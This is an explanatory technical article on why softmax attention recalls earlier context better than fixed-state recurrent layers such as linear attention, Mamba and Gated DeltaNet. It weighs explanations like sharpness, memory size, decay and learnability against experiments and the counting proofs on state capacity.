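# Why softmax attention outperforms fixed recurrent state in language models: is it selective access to the full context?

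## How attention and recurrent state use earlier text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Almost all current models do this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the tokens so far to compute the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Good predictions often depend on much earlier text, and models use one of two main designs to access it. Transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which underlie most large language models, keep a record of every earlier token and use softmax attention to compare the current position with all of them. Recurrent models carry forward only a fixed-size memory, which they update at each token.

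Their fixed memory lets recurrent models process long texts with less compute, and their average predictions can come close to a transformer's. However, according to Lindqvist and Orvieto's *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), they often do worse at retrieving something from earlier in the text, even when their overall language modeling is comparable. A natural explanation is that softmax attention can select whatever it needs from the full context, while a fixed state holds only a compressed blend. This explanation combines several differences between the two kinds of layer, and separating them requires the formulas.

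### Prediction and loss

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) describes the architecture shared by the language models it compares. Each model turns every token into a vector of d numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last layer's output into probabilities over the vocabulary. In each layer, a sequence mixer moves information between positions, and then a small feedforward network transforms each position separately. Softmax attention and the recurrent alternatives are all sequence mixers, so in principle one can replace another without changing the rest of the model.

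Training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is that probability, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. A model whose average loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's gives the correct token about 10% more probability, as a geometric mean. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss.

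An average loss can hide a specific weakness. If a model's loss is 0.2 nats higher on one token in fifty and unchanged elsewhere, its average loss rises by only 0.004 nats. Researchers therefore often break the loss down by kind of token or by position. In *Forgetting Transformer*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) plot it against position in the text. A curve that keeps falling indicates that the model still gains from additional context, while a flat stretch suggests that it has stopped gaining.

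### Softmax attention

At each position i the sequence mixer receives a vector xᵢ. Three learned matrices turn it into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys serve only for matching. The values are what the layer passes on. The output at position t is

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ,  with  wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ),

where both sums run over all positions up to t. The dot product qₜ·kᵢ measures how well the current query matches an earlier key. The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between them, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. (Real layers first divide the dot products by √d, which the formulas here leave out, and run several such computations, or heads, side by side.)

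Softmax attention combines three separate properties, and a layer can have one without the others. Full-sequence visibility means that the layer can reach every earlier token directly, however far back it is. Content-based selection means that each token's weight depends on a computed match between its key and the query. Sharpness means that the weights can concentrate on one or a few tokens rather than spread evenly, which the exponential makes possible.

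A model with softmax attention computes each output using all earlier keys and values, so it must store them in a key-value cache that grows with the text. It compares each new token with every key in the cache, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

### From a sum to a recurrence

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed how to avoid the growing cache by giving up the exponential. In the simplest version the normalization goes too, and the weight of an earlier token is just the dot product:

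oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ.

Now (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ is a number times a vector, and one can regroup it as (kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀqₜ. The product kᵢvᵢᵀ is a d × d matrix that contains only the earlier token's key and value. The query is the same in every term of the sum, so it comes out in front of nothing but a sum of such matrices:

oₜ = (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀ qₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

The matrix Sₜ at one position differs from the matrix at the previous position by a single term. Hence

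Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

This is linear attention written as a recurrence. For each token, the model adds one matrix to its state and reads the result with the current query, so it doesn't need to keep earlier keys and values. The recurrent and parallel forms give identical outputs, so training can use the parallel form, or process the text in chunks, while generation uses the recurrent form with constant compute per token.

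In the sum form of plain linear attention, every earlier token still contributes, at any distance, with a weight that depends on content. But without softmax's exponential, linear attention can't keep the tokens separate until the query arrives, because its state holds only their total.

The exponential prevents this regrouping, which works only if the match between query and key can be written as a dot product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ turns each vector into a list of features. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the exponential would need an infinitely long list, so an exact recurrent version of softmax attention would need an infinite state, though the exponential's Taylor series gives finite approximations. Even squaring the dot product instead of exponentiating it takes d² features, or 16,384 per head when d is 128. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a function that is quick to compute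 and keeps all features positive. They kept the normalization by maintaining a second running sum, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ), and dividing by zₜ·φ(qₜ). Lin and colleagues point out that many later designs, including Mamba-2, drop this division.

The 2020 experiments covered image generation and speech recognition, where linear attention came close to softmax. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) reports that plain linear attention trails transformers by a large margin on language. That gap is the reason for the modifications described below.

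### Two keys and one query

A small example shows the effect of the exponential. Suppose two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the current query is (10, 0). The first key points in the same direction as the query, and the second points in a similar direction. Their dot products with the query are 10 and 8.

Suppose two earlier tokens have query-key scores of 10 and 8. Softmax attention gives the first a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸), about 0.88, and the second about 0.12. Linear attention with normalization gives them 10/18 and 8/18, or about 0.56 and 0.44. Both layers select by content, since both give the higher-scoring token more weight, but softmax attention comes closer to selecting only that token.

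The difference grows as the query vector gets longer. Doubling it to (20, 0) moves the softmax weights to 0.98 and 0.02, because the exponential depends on the gap between the scores, which also doubles. The linear weights don't change, since they depend on the ratio of the scores. Training can therefore make softmax attention sharper by scaling up queries or keys. Sharpness matters more in longer texts. If a thousand tokens share the second key and the query is (60, 0), softmax attention still puts 99% of its weight on the single correct token, while linear attention puts about 0.1% there, whatever the length of the query vector.

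Plain linear attention relies on the keys being well separated. If all keys have length 1 and are orthogonal, reading the state with any one of them returns its value exactly. But a d-dimensional space can hold at most d orthogonal keys, and Yang and colleagues note that memory collisions are unavoidable beyond that number. A different φ would change the numbers in the example, and stacking layers helps in ways that a single layer cannot show. The example isolates the mechanism but gives little indication of how often it hurts performance on real text.

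### The forget gate and the delta rule

Plain linear attention only adds to its state, so old material stays at full strength and the state fills up with overlapping associations. Most current designs address this with one or both of two changes to the update.

The forget gate shrinks the old state before adding to it:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,  with αₜ between 0 and 1.

The model computes αₜ from the current input, typically with a small learned function, so it can keep nearly all of the state at one token and erase it at the next. This is called data-dependent decay; some earlier models used a fixed rate. A token's contribution is multiplied by every gate applied after it is written, so retaining it over long distances requires gates very close to 1. With a constant gate of 0.99, less than 1% of the contribution remains after 512 tokens. With a constant gate of 0.999, about 60% remains after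 512 tokens, but under 2% after 4,096.

The delta rule works on one association at a time. Before writing, the layer reads what the state currently returns for the new key, vₒₗd = Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ, and moves that stored answer toward the new value by a fraction βₜ, which the model also computes from the input. Written out, with keys of length 1,

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

When βₜ = 0 the state does not change, and when βₜ = 1 the new value fully replaces the old one. The update can also be read as a gradient descent step on the squared error between the value the state returns for kₜ and the value it should return.

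With the two keys from the example, plain addition produces a state that returns v₁ + 0.8v₂ for the first key and 0.8v₁ + v₂ for the second. Under the delta rule with βₜ = 1, the second key returns exactly v₂, but the first returns 0.36v₁ + 0.8v₂, which is mostly the wrong value. The rule stores the newest association accurately by partly erasing older ones with similar keys. This would be desirable if the two keys were identical, say because the text corrects an earlier fact, since the delta rule would then return only the current value instead of the sum of both. Lindqvist and Orvieto observe that both modifications introduce a bias toward recent text.

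Yang and colleagues regard the forget gate and the delta rule as complementary. A forget gate that applies one number to the whole state cannot remove a single association without weakening all the others, while the delta rule can change a single association but cannot quickly clear the state when the subject changes. Their Gated DeltaNet combines the two. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refines its gate in Kimi Delta Attention, which decays each channel (row) of the state at its own rate.

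| Model | New state Sₜ | Forget gate | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | none | no |
| Mamba-2 | αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | one rate per head | no |
| Gated linear attention | Diag(αₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | one rate per channel | no |
| DeltaNet | (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | none | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | one rate per head | yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Diag(αₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | one rate per channel | yes |
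| RWKV-7 | (Diag(αₜ) − (aₜ⊙k̂ₜ)k̂ₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | one rate per channel | a looser variant |

The formulas follow the compilation by Lindqvist and Orvieto. Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the channel rates on its diagonal, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. RWKV-7, from a separate line of recurrent language models, uses its own vector aₜ to set how strongly it erases along a direction k̂ₜ, so it can erase and write with different strengths. Mamba-2 comes from research on state-space models, which are recurrent layers that update their state by a linear rule whose coefficients may depend on the input. But its update has the same form as linear attention with a forget gate, so the name "fixed-state model" can cover all of them.

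Some of the largest models use these layers, usually in hybrids that also include softmax attention. Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 contain Gated DeltaNet layers. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) announced K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention. It has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 softmax attention layers, according to Kimi's model card.

### How much memory each layer needs

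*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the configuration of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, to compare the memory that one attention layer needs during generation with the memory that one Gated DeltaNet layer needs in the hybrid version of the model. The comparison assumes a text of about 32,000 tokens and 16 bits per number.

| Layer | Numbers held | Memory | Growth with the text |
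|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, 32 key-value heads | 268.4 million | 512 MiB | at every token |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | 67.1 million | 128 MiB | at every token |
| Sliding-window attention, 4,096 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 8.39 million | 16 MiB | up to 4,096 tokens |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB | none |

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache without changing how the layer selects tokens. Sliding-window attention applies softmax attention to only the most recent tokens. Its memory is bounded, like that of a recurrent state, but it loses information differently. It keeps the tokens inside the window separate and exact, and drops older ones completely.

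Grouped-query attention in this configuration adds 4 KiB to the cache per token, so the Gated DeltaNet state takes up as much memory as the cache for about 270 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache for one layer would reach 4 GiB, while the state would still be 1.05 MiB.

Size in bytes may not fully explain any recall deficit, because it is only a loose guide to how much text a state can hold. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a text of 32,000 tokens takes roughly half a million bits. The state has nearly nine million, enough in principle to hold the whole text many times over. But this doesn't establish that a layer can store the text by adding matrices and retrieve it with one multiplication.

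### Associative recall

Associative recall means producing what followed a cue when the cue appears again in the same text. Lindqvist and Orvieto illustrate it with the sentence "Maya left her notebook in the kitchen before heading to work." If the text later continues with "her notebook in the", a model that has the first sentence available should predict "kitchen". General knowledge helps little because a notebook could be in many places, so the model has to get the answer from the context.

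Real text mixes this ability with grammar, world knowledge and guesswork, so researchers also test it on random symbols. Early versions of the test had a list of pairs, a small vocabulary and one question at the end. Arora and colleagues found that this was too easy. Models that mix positions with long convolutions and gates solved it perfectly and still trailed attention at recall on real text. They proposed multi-query associative recall, or MQAR, which asks many questions in one sequence and draws on a vocabulary larger than the model's vector dimension. A short instance is

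A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

with the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The letters are the keys of the task and the digits its values. These are tokens, and one should not confuse them with the key and value vectors inside a layer, although a good solution links the two. Formally, for each token that has occurred before, the model must output the token that came right after the earlier occurrence.

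Lindqvist and Orvieto's version of the task uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. Each sequence starts with the key-value pairs, followed by a repeated filler token with queries scattered through it. The pairing is random and new each time, so a model cannot memorize it in training, and a random guess among the values has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right. The task gets harder as the number of pairs grows, so it measures how many associations a layer can store and retrieve. Because it measures nothing else, its results are easy to interpret, but it is unclear how far they apply to ordinary text.

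### The short convolution

A single layer as defined so far cannot solve this task. When A appears for the second time, its query matches the key from the first A, but the value stored there also comes from A. The answer, 4, is one position later, where the key comes from 4. To solve the task, that key must also contain information about the token before it.

Transformers commonly solve this with two layers, one to bring in information about the previous token and one to do the matching. Researchers call the resulting circuit an induction head. Many recurrent designs take a shortcut. Before the queries, keys and values enter the recurrence, each passes through a short convolution, usually four tokens wide:

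uₜ → c₀⊙uₜ + c₁⊙uₜ₋₁ + c₂⊙uₜ₋₂ + c₃⊙uₜ₋₃,

with learned coefficients c₀ to c₃. If the convolution for the keys puts its weight on the previous token and the one for the values on the current token, the layer writes "A goes with 4" in a single step, and a later A retrieves it.

The convolution reaches back only three tokens, so it provides no long-range memory of its own. But if only one of the models being compared has it, a difference in recall may come from the convolution rather than from attention or recurrence. Lindqvist and Orvieto put the same surrounding layer, including the convolution, around every mixer they test. Transformers can use the idea too. Lin and colleagues give their improved transformer a two-token version, in which each key and value blends the current token with the previous one.

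## What recurrent models lose, and the explanations offered

In 2023 several language models without attention came close to transformers in average loss, and some solved the recall tests of the time perfectly. It was unclear what, if anything, they did worse than transformers. *Zoology* was an early attempt to find out by measuring the loss separately for different kinds of tokens.

### Loss on repeated word pairs

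Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They compared transformers mainly with gated convolutions, layers that mix positions through long filters and multiply the result, entry by entry, by another transformed copy of the input. The filters don't change after training, so the weight a filter gives to an earlier token depends only on how far back the token is. H3 and Hyena are gated convolutions. An early version of RWKV also counts as one, because its recurrence is equivalent to a convolution.

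The transformers had lower loss at every size. To locate the difference, Arora and colleagues looked at bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. They defined an associative recall hit, or AR hit, as the second token of a bigram that had already appeared in the same text but had appeared at most 1,250 times in training. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete without looking back. In one of their examples, the restaurant name "Maison Bergey" reappears after more than 700 tokens. After the second "Maison", a 350-million-parameter transformer correctly predicted "Ber", while an RWKV model of the same size predicted "Bl".

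Associative recall (AR) hits made up 6.4% of the tokens. Among models with about 360 million parameters, the transformer's perplexity on AR hits was 1.98 and RWKV's was 3.82. On all other tokens, RWKV's perplexity was slightly lower, at 10.51 against 10.62. Even a transformer with 70 million parameters predicted AR hits better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

The best-known figure from *Zoology* is that AR hits account for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention. This share is the difference in loss on AR hits, multiplied by their fraction of all tokens and divided by the difference in average loss. For the RWKV model above, the difference on AR hits is 0.66 nats and they make up 6.4% of tokens, so they contribute 0.042 nats. The model's average loss is 0.036 nats worse than the transformer's, so AR hits account for more than the whole gap, and the paper lists 100%.

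The 82% is an average over three kinds of gated convolution at three sizes, with individual values from 58% to 100%. It is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests, since recomputing the nine values from the published perplexities and the 6.4% share gives an average of about 75%, partly because one Hyena model comes out at 65% instead of the listed 98%. For the largest pair of models, which have 1.4 billion parameters each and were trained on five times as much data, the paper reports only 40%.

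The figure also doesn't carry over to newer recurrent models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, applied the same split to Mamba. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba's loss was 0.12 nats higher than a transformer's on AR hits and 0.02 nats higher elsewhere. Mamba still trails the transformer most on AR hits, but these are so few that they account for only about a quarter of the total gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found the gap similarly concentrated on AR hits in other fixed-state models, on text where AR hits are only 1.7% of tokens.

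Models with similar average loss can still differ widely on particular tasks. In the 2024 comparison, the transformer averaged 47.6% on common-sense questions with short prompts, and Mamba averaged 46.8%. On extracting facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 73% and Mamba 13%.

A repeated bigram is only a rough sign that a prediction depends on recall. If a text mentions Tim Rice, then Tim Cook, then Tim Rice again, the last "Rice" is an AR hit, but even a model with a perfect memory of both names has two possible continuations after "Tim". *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, which counts a repeated bigram only if its first token has not appeared between the two occurrences. Under the looser definition, all models, including transformers, get worse more quickly with distance.

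Arora and colleagues also tested the link to recall by modifying a model. They gave three layers of a simplified gated convolution model softmax attention that acted only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. At about 360 million parameters, perplexity on AR hits fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. With the same amount of attention at random positions, it was 6.17. Attention at repeated tokens therefore removes most of the deficit. But the change introduced direct access to old tokens, content-based weights, the exponential and a growing cache all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

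### The same pattern at eight billion parameters

The deficit could have been limited to small models with little training. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters. All three trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, and Mamba-2 and the transformer also had a longer run on 3.5 trillion. After the longer run, Mamba-2 averaged 54.7% on 12 standard benchmarks, slightly ahead of the transformer's 53.2%.

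The exceptions were tasks that depend on the prompt. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, in which the model answers with a letter from A to D. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, and with five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46% and Mamba-2 scored 29%, not much above chance. Mamba-2 matched the transformer when the prompt contained only the question and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer. It apparently had the knowledge but couldn't reliably connect an answer in the prompt with its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the lettered version had shrunk to 1.4 points.

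More training did not fix the other weakness. In the Phonebook task, the prompt lists random names and phone numbers, gives two example questions with answers, and then asks for one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Both Mamba models began to fail at around 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after the longer run. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the correct places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

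A few softmax attention layers were enough to fix this. A hybrid with four such layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, and a version adapted to long texts solved Phonebook perfectly with more than 150,000 tokens in the prompt.

It is less clear whether recurrent models lose anything beyond recall. *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2025) reports that Mamba and RWKV have higher loss than transformers on kinds of text absent from training, even when pre-training performance is equal. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that three fixed-state designs generally had lower perplexity than a transformer on outside text at equal training compute. The studies match their models in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. There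 is no such conflict on retrieval. At 7 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues' transformer scored 60% at finding a question and its answer in a long text, while the fixed-state models scored 21% to 31%.

### Six explanations

A good explanation has to fit near-equal averages, a large deficit in exact reproduction, and answers that are partly right. Six are in circulation:

- Full-sequence visibility: softmax attention can go back to any earlier token, while a recurrent model has only its state.
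- Content-based selection: softmax attention finds the relevant token by matching, wherever it is.
- Sharpness: softmax attention can single out one token, while a fixed-state layer returns a blend.
- Memory size: a fixed state eventually runs out of room.
- Decay and recency bias: forget gates and delta-rule updates weaken or overwrite old material, sometimes while there is still room for it.
- Learnability: recurrent models could recall much more than they do, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to.

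*Zoology* favored content-based selection as the explanation, and there is good evidence for it in the case of gated convolutions. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang explain in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that attention compares tokens before moving the matching information forward, while a convolution has to move tokens before comparing them. A filter that moves one token forward by six positions moves every token by six, so if matching tokens lie at many distances, the model needs many filters and therefore a wider layer. On MQAR, an artificial recall task with many queries, gated convolutions needed a vector dimension at least as large as the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy. Attention solved every sequence length up to 512 with a dimension of 64.

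This argument does not apply to linear attention or DeltaNet, which select by content. If they still recall poorly, it must be because they select too weakly, too early, or from a memory that no longer contains the answer.

Memory size is the obvious alternative explanation. In the 2024 comparison, Arora and colleagues varied the state size of several architectures and tested them on MQAR. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. But recall differed considerably between architectures with the same state size, so state size alone can't explain the differences.

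Storing the full context would not by itself make linear attention sharper. If a linear attention layer cached every earlier key and value and recomputed its weighted sum for each query, its memory would grow with the text, but its output would not change. A bigger memory helps only if the layer also reads it in a way that uses the extra detail, as softmax attention does.

Decay and limited memory size both make old information disappear, but a state runs out of room only as the model writes more to it, while a strong forget gate erases old associations even if the model has written little since. Shen and colleagues compared three fixed-state designs, one without decay, one with a fixed decay rate and one with data-dependent decay. On the retrieval test, the design without decay did best of the three at 3 billion parameters, and the one with data-dependent decay did best at 7 billion. The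 designs also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of decay.

Unlike the other five explanations, learnability attributes the deficit to what the model has learned, though the architecture may still make recall harder to learn. The MMLU result fits this explanation well, since Mamba-2 nearly caught up with more training alone. The Phonebook result fits less well but doesn't rule it out. Ordinary text contains few predictions that require exact recall, so training on more of it may teach recall inefficiently. Waleffe and colleagues expected fine-tuning on Phonebook to help.

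### Choosing before or after the question

Both softmax attention and fixed-state models can select by content when they read from memory, but a fixed-state model also has to select when it writes. Suppose a prompt contains a phone book followed by a question about one person. Softmax attention stores every entry and selects among them once the question supplies the name. A fixed-state model computes how strongly to write each entry and how much older material to erase as the entry arrives, before the question names anyone. When the question arrives, the model can still select by content, but only from what its state has kept.

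*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) points out that how hard it is for a recurrent model to choose what to store as it reads depends on the order of the text. The model needs to keep only one fact if the question comes before the document, but may need to keep all of them if the document comes first.

They study this with a task based on set disjointness, a standard problem in the theory of communication. The model reads two lists of tokens and must name the token that is in both, as in

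7 11 17 16 4 6 9 * 8 1 5 6 → 6.

When a recurrent model compares two lists, it can check the tokens of the second only against what it has stored of the first. The memory it needs therefore depends on the length of the first list, so the task is easier when the shorter list comes first. In experiments with lists of up to 1,024 tokens, recurrent models did better in that order, and the difference tended to be larger when their states were small. A non-causal variant, which had access to the whole input while processing it, depended much less on the order. Repeating the prompt has a similar purpose, since the model already has the question on the second pass, although transformers also gain from repetition.

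A recurrent model can sometimes choose what to store as it reads, if the tokens themselves indicate what is important. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes a table of keys and values hidden among distractors. In one version, the distractors look different from the table's keys, so a write gate can learn to ignore them, and five of ten training runs succeeded. In a harder version, the distractors reuse the table's keys, so a gate that recognizes keys has no basis for telling a distractor from a real entry.

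Waleffe and colleagues tested full-size models with the question placed first. Their Reversed Phonebook prompt names the person before the list begins, so a model could in principle ignore every other entry. The Mamba models did better than on the standard version, but their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. Memory size alone does not easily explain this drop, because one phone number takes little room to store. Either the models had not learned to use the early name to control what they stored, or later updates damaged the number after they had stored it.

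### Going through the book again

Shen and colleagues offered an early account of why attention has the advantage. They rewrite softmax attention as a recurrence that starts again from the first token whenever there is a new query. For the query qₜ, begin with s₀ = 0 and, for j from 1 to t, compute

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + exp(qₜ·kⱼ),

oⱼ = (sⱼ₋₁/sⱼ) oⱼ₋₁ + (1 − sⱼ₋₁/sⱼ) vⱼ.

Here sⱼ is the total weight so far, and oⱼ is the weighted average of the values so far. Each step moves the average toward the new value by the new token's share of the total weight. With scores of 10 and 8, the average is v₁ after the first token and 0.88v₁ + 0.12v₂ after the second. After the last token, the average exactly equals the output of ordinary softmax attention.

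Shen and colleagues conclude that linear models have difficulty retaining their input accurately because they never go back to it. In their analogy, "Going Through a Book", a linear model is like someone who reads the book once and answers from notes, while attention is like someone who opens the book again for every question.

Because the query is known in advance, the recurrence can discard everything that query doesn't need. It carries only a single number and a single vector from one token to the next, far less than the matrix in linear attention. However, all the keys and values have to remain available for the next pass.

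But rereading can't be the full explanation. If the layer used the weights of normalized linear attention instead of the exponential, it would still go through the whole book for every query but gain nothing, as in the thought experiment above. Rereading helps only when the weights depend on the query in a way that the layer could not have summarized in advance. The book account thus combines a complete record, selection at reading time and a nonlinear weighting such as the exponential.

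### Two meanings of "visibility"

It is tempting to say that attention wins because it "sees" the whole text. Two kinds of model show that this phrase is ambiguous.

A sliding-window attention layer has exact access only to the tokens in its window. Stacking layers can carry information further, by at most one window per layer, but only the information that the intermediate layers pass on. With a window of 64 tokens, it would take 64 layers to cover the same distance as one layer with a window of 4,096. On the Pile, Arora and colleagues found that most AR hits lie within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence, with a long tail beyond that. A sliding-window model may therefore do well on average and still fail completely on distant facts, which makes experiments that vary the window size informative.

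In a recurrent model, by contrast, every earlier token can influence the state, and therefore the output, but no token has its own entry that a query could read separately. The nearly correct phone numbers are what one would expect from such a memory, because the right entry affected the output but the model could not retrieve it exactly.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) examines this in hybrid models by letting a model process a context, keeping either the key-value cache or the recurrent state, resetting the other, and continuing with a query. It concludes that the recurrent state does not work as an addressable memory for retrieval. However, training a hybrid may put little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn retrieval, because the attention layers can do it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that have only a recurrent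 state.

If visibility means influence, a lack of it can't explain why plain linear attention recalls badly, because every earlier token can influence the output. Recurrent models do lack visibility in the sense of being able to read any single token accurately, but that definition already includes sharpness and sufficient memory, which makes the explanation nearly circular. The cleanest test of direct access alone is to remove distant tokens from softmax attention without changing how it selects among the rest.

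### What each explanation predicts

Several of the explanations could be true together, and replacing attention with recurrence changes most of the relevant parts at once. Experiments that aim to change one part are more informative, although few isolate it completely. For example, shortening the window also shrinks the cache, and longer feature lists can make linear attention sharper but also enlarge its state. The table lists the result to expect from each change if the corresponding explanation is correct.

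| Explanation | If the part is removed or reduced | If the part is added or enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence visibility | Softmax attention restricted to a window cannot recall older text, and shorter windows do more damage | A few full attention layers restore distant recall in a window model |
| Content-based selection | Attention whose weights depend only on position recalls poorly, even with a full cache | Gated convolutions recall better once their filters depend on the input |
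| Sharpness | Attention with flatter weights recalls worse, although it still stores every token | A fixed-state layer with sharper weights recalls better at the same state size |
| Memory size | A smaller state holds fewer associations | Recall improves as the state grows, with the update rule unchanged |
| Decay and recency bias | A recurrent model without a forget gate recalls distant text better | Softmax attention with a forget gate recalls distant text worse |
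| Learnability | Training text with fewer repetitions widens the recall gap | Training that rewards recall narrows the gap without any change to the architecture |

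## Proofs about what a fixed-size state can hold

Of the six explanations, memory size comes closest to being mathematically necessary. A state with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a fixed number of texts. A theorem can establish this for every possible setting of the weights, which no experiment can do. But the theorem only limits the best a model could do, and a trained model may do much worse for unrelated reasons.

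### Counting the possible pasts

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the basic limit for any model that carries the past in a state of b bits. The model reads a string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, followed by a marker, and must then repeat the string.

From the marker onward, everything the model writes depends on its state alone. The state has at most 2ᵇ settings, so the model can write at most 2ᵇ different strings. But there are Vᴸ strings that it might have to repeat, all equally likely. Hence

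P(perfect copy) ≤ 2ᵇ / Vᴸ.

A state that is one bit short of L·log₂V succeeds at most half the time, and each further missing bit halves that limit. With ten bits missing, the limit is below 0.1%.

The argument holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so making the network larger without enlarging its state doesn't help. It does rely on random strings, and a state could hold more ordinary text, which is predictable enough to compress. The argument also applies only to perfect copying, so a model that gets 99 tokens in 100 right counts as a failure.

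### Copying by matching short runs

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that can copy. The first layer gives each position a short code for the last n tokens. The second layer compares the current code with all earlier ones to find where the same n tokens appeared, then passes on the token that followed them. For example, after writing "q x f", the model finds "q x f" in the original and writes the token that came next.

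This method can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For a string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Vⁿ. With 4,096 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and runs of three tokens, that is less than one in a million. The width of the layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, so a small transformer can copy very long strings.

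The transformer's cache grows in proportion to the text, which Jelassi and colleagues point out is close to the minimum that the counting argument allows. The transformer is subject to the same limit as a recurrent model, but it meets that limit by adding memory as it reads. The proofs therefore show that growing memory has an advantage over fixed memory. They don't show whether sharp attention or content-based selection helps, because the limit applies to a fixed state however the model reads it.

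Their experiments, from early 2024, compared transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer, while a transformer with the position scheme from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. This transformer began to make errors when the test strings contained repeated runs of five or more letters, so it had apparently learned the matching method. In a related lookup task, the recurrent models generalized perfectly to longer strings when the run to look up came before the string, but poorly when it came after.

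### Enough bits, but how many are usable?

Copying 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 requires storing 4,096 × 14.97 bits, or about 61,000. One Gated DeltaNet layer of the hybrid Olmo model holds 552,960 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 8.8 million bits, which is 144 times as much. The tokens would exceed the capacity of that one layer only beyond about 590,000 tokens, and a model has many such layers.

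The number of bits in the state therefore does not explain why a recurrent model of this size would fail to copy 4,096 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, calculating that even 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They also found that pretrained Mamba models copied ordinary text far worse than transformers, even when the state had enough bits to hold the text.

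The count doesn't show how many of those bits a model can use, and one result suggests that many are unusable. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, which makes it harder to compress, copying got worse for all models but much more so for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model failed on every string of 300 tokens. We would expect this if usable capacity were far below the nominal figure, although shuffled text is also unlike anything the models had trained on.

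*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) applies the counting argument to facts instead of whole strings. Its upper limit on the number of facts that linear attention and Mamba can hold is the number of bits in the state divided by the number of bits each fact requires. Each fact requires roughly log₂V − 1 bits if the model may make almost no errors. For the Gated DeltaNet layer, the limit is about 630,000 facts. A more realistic estimate requires a theory of how the layer writes and reads.

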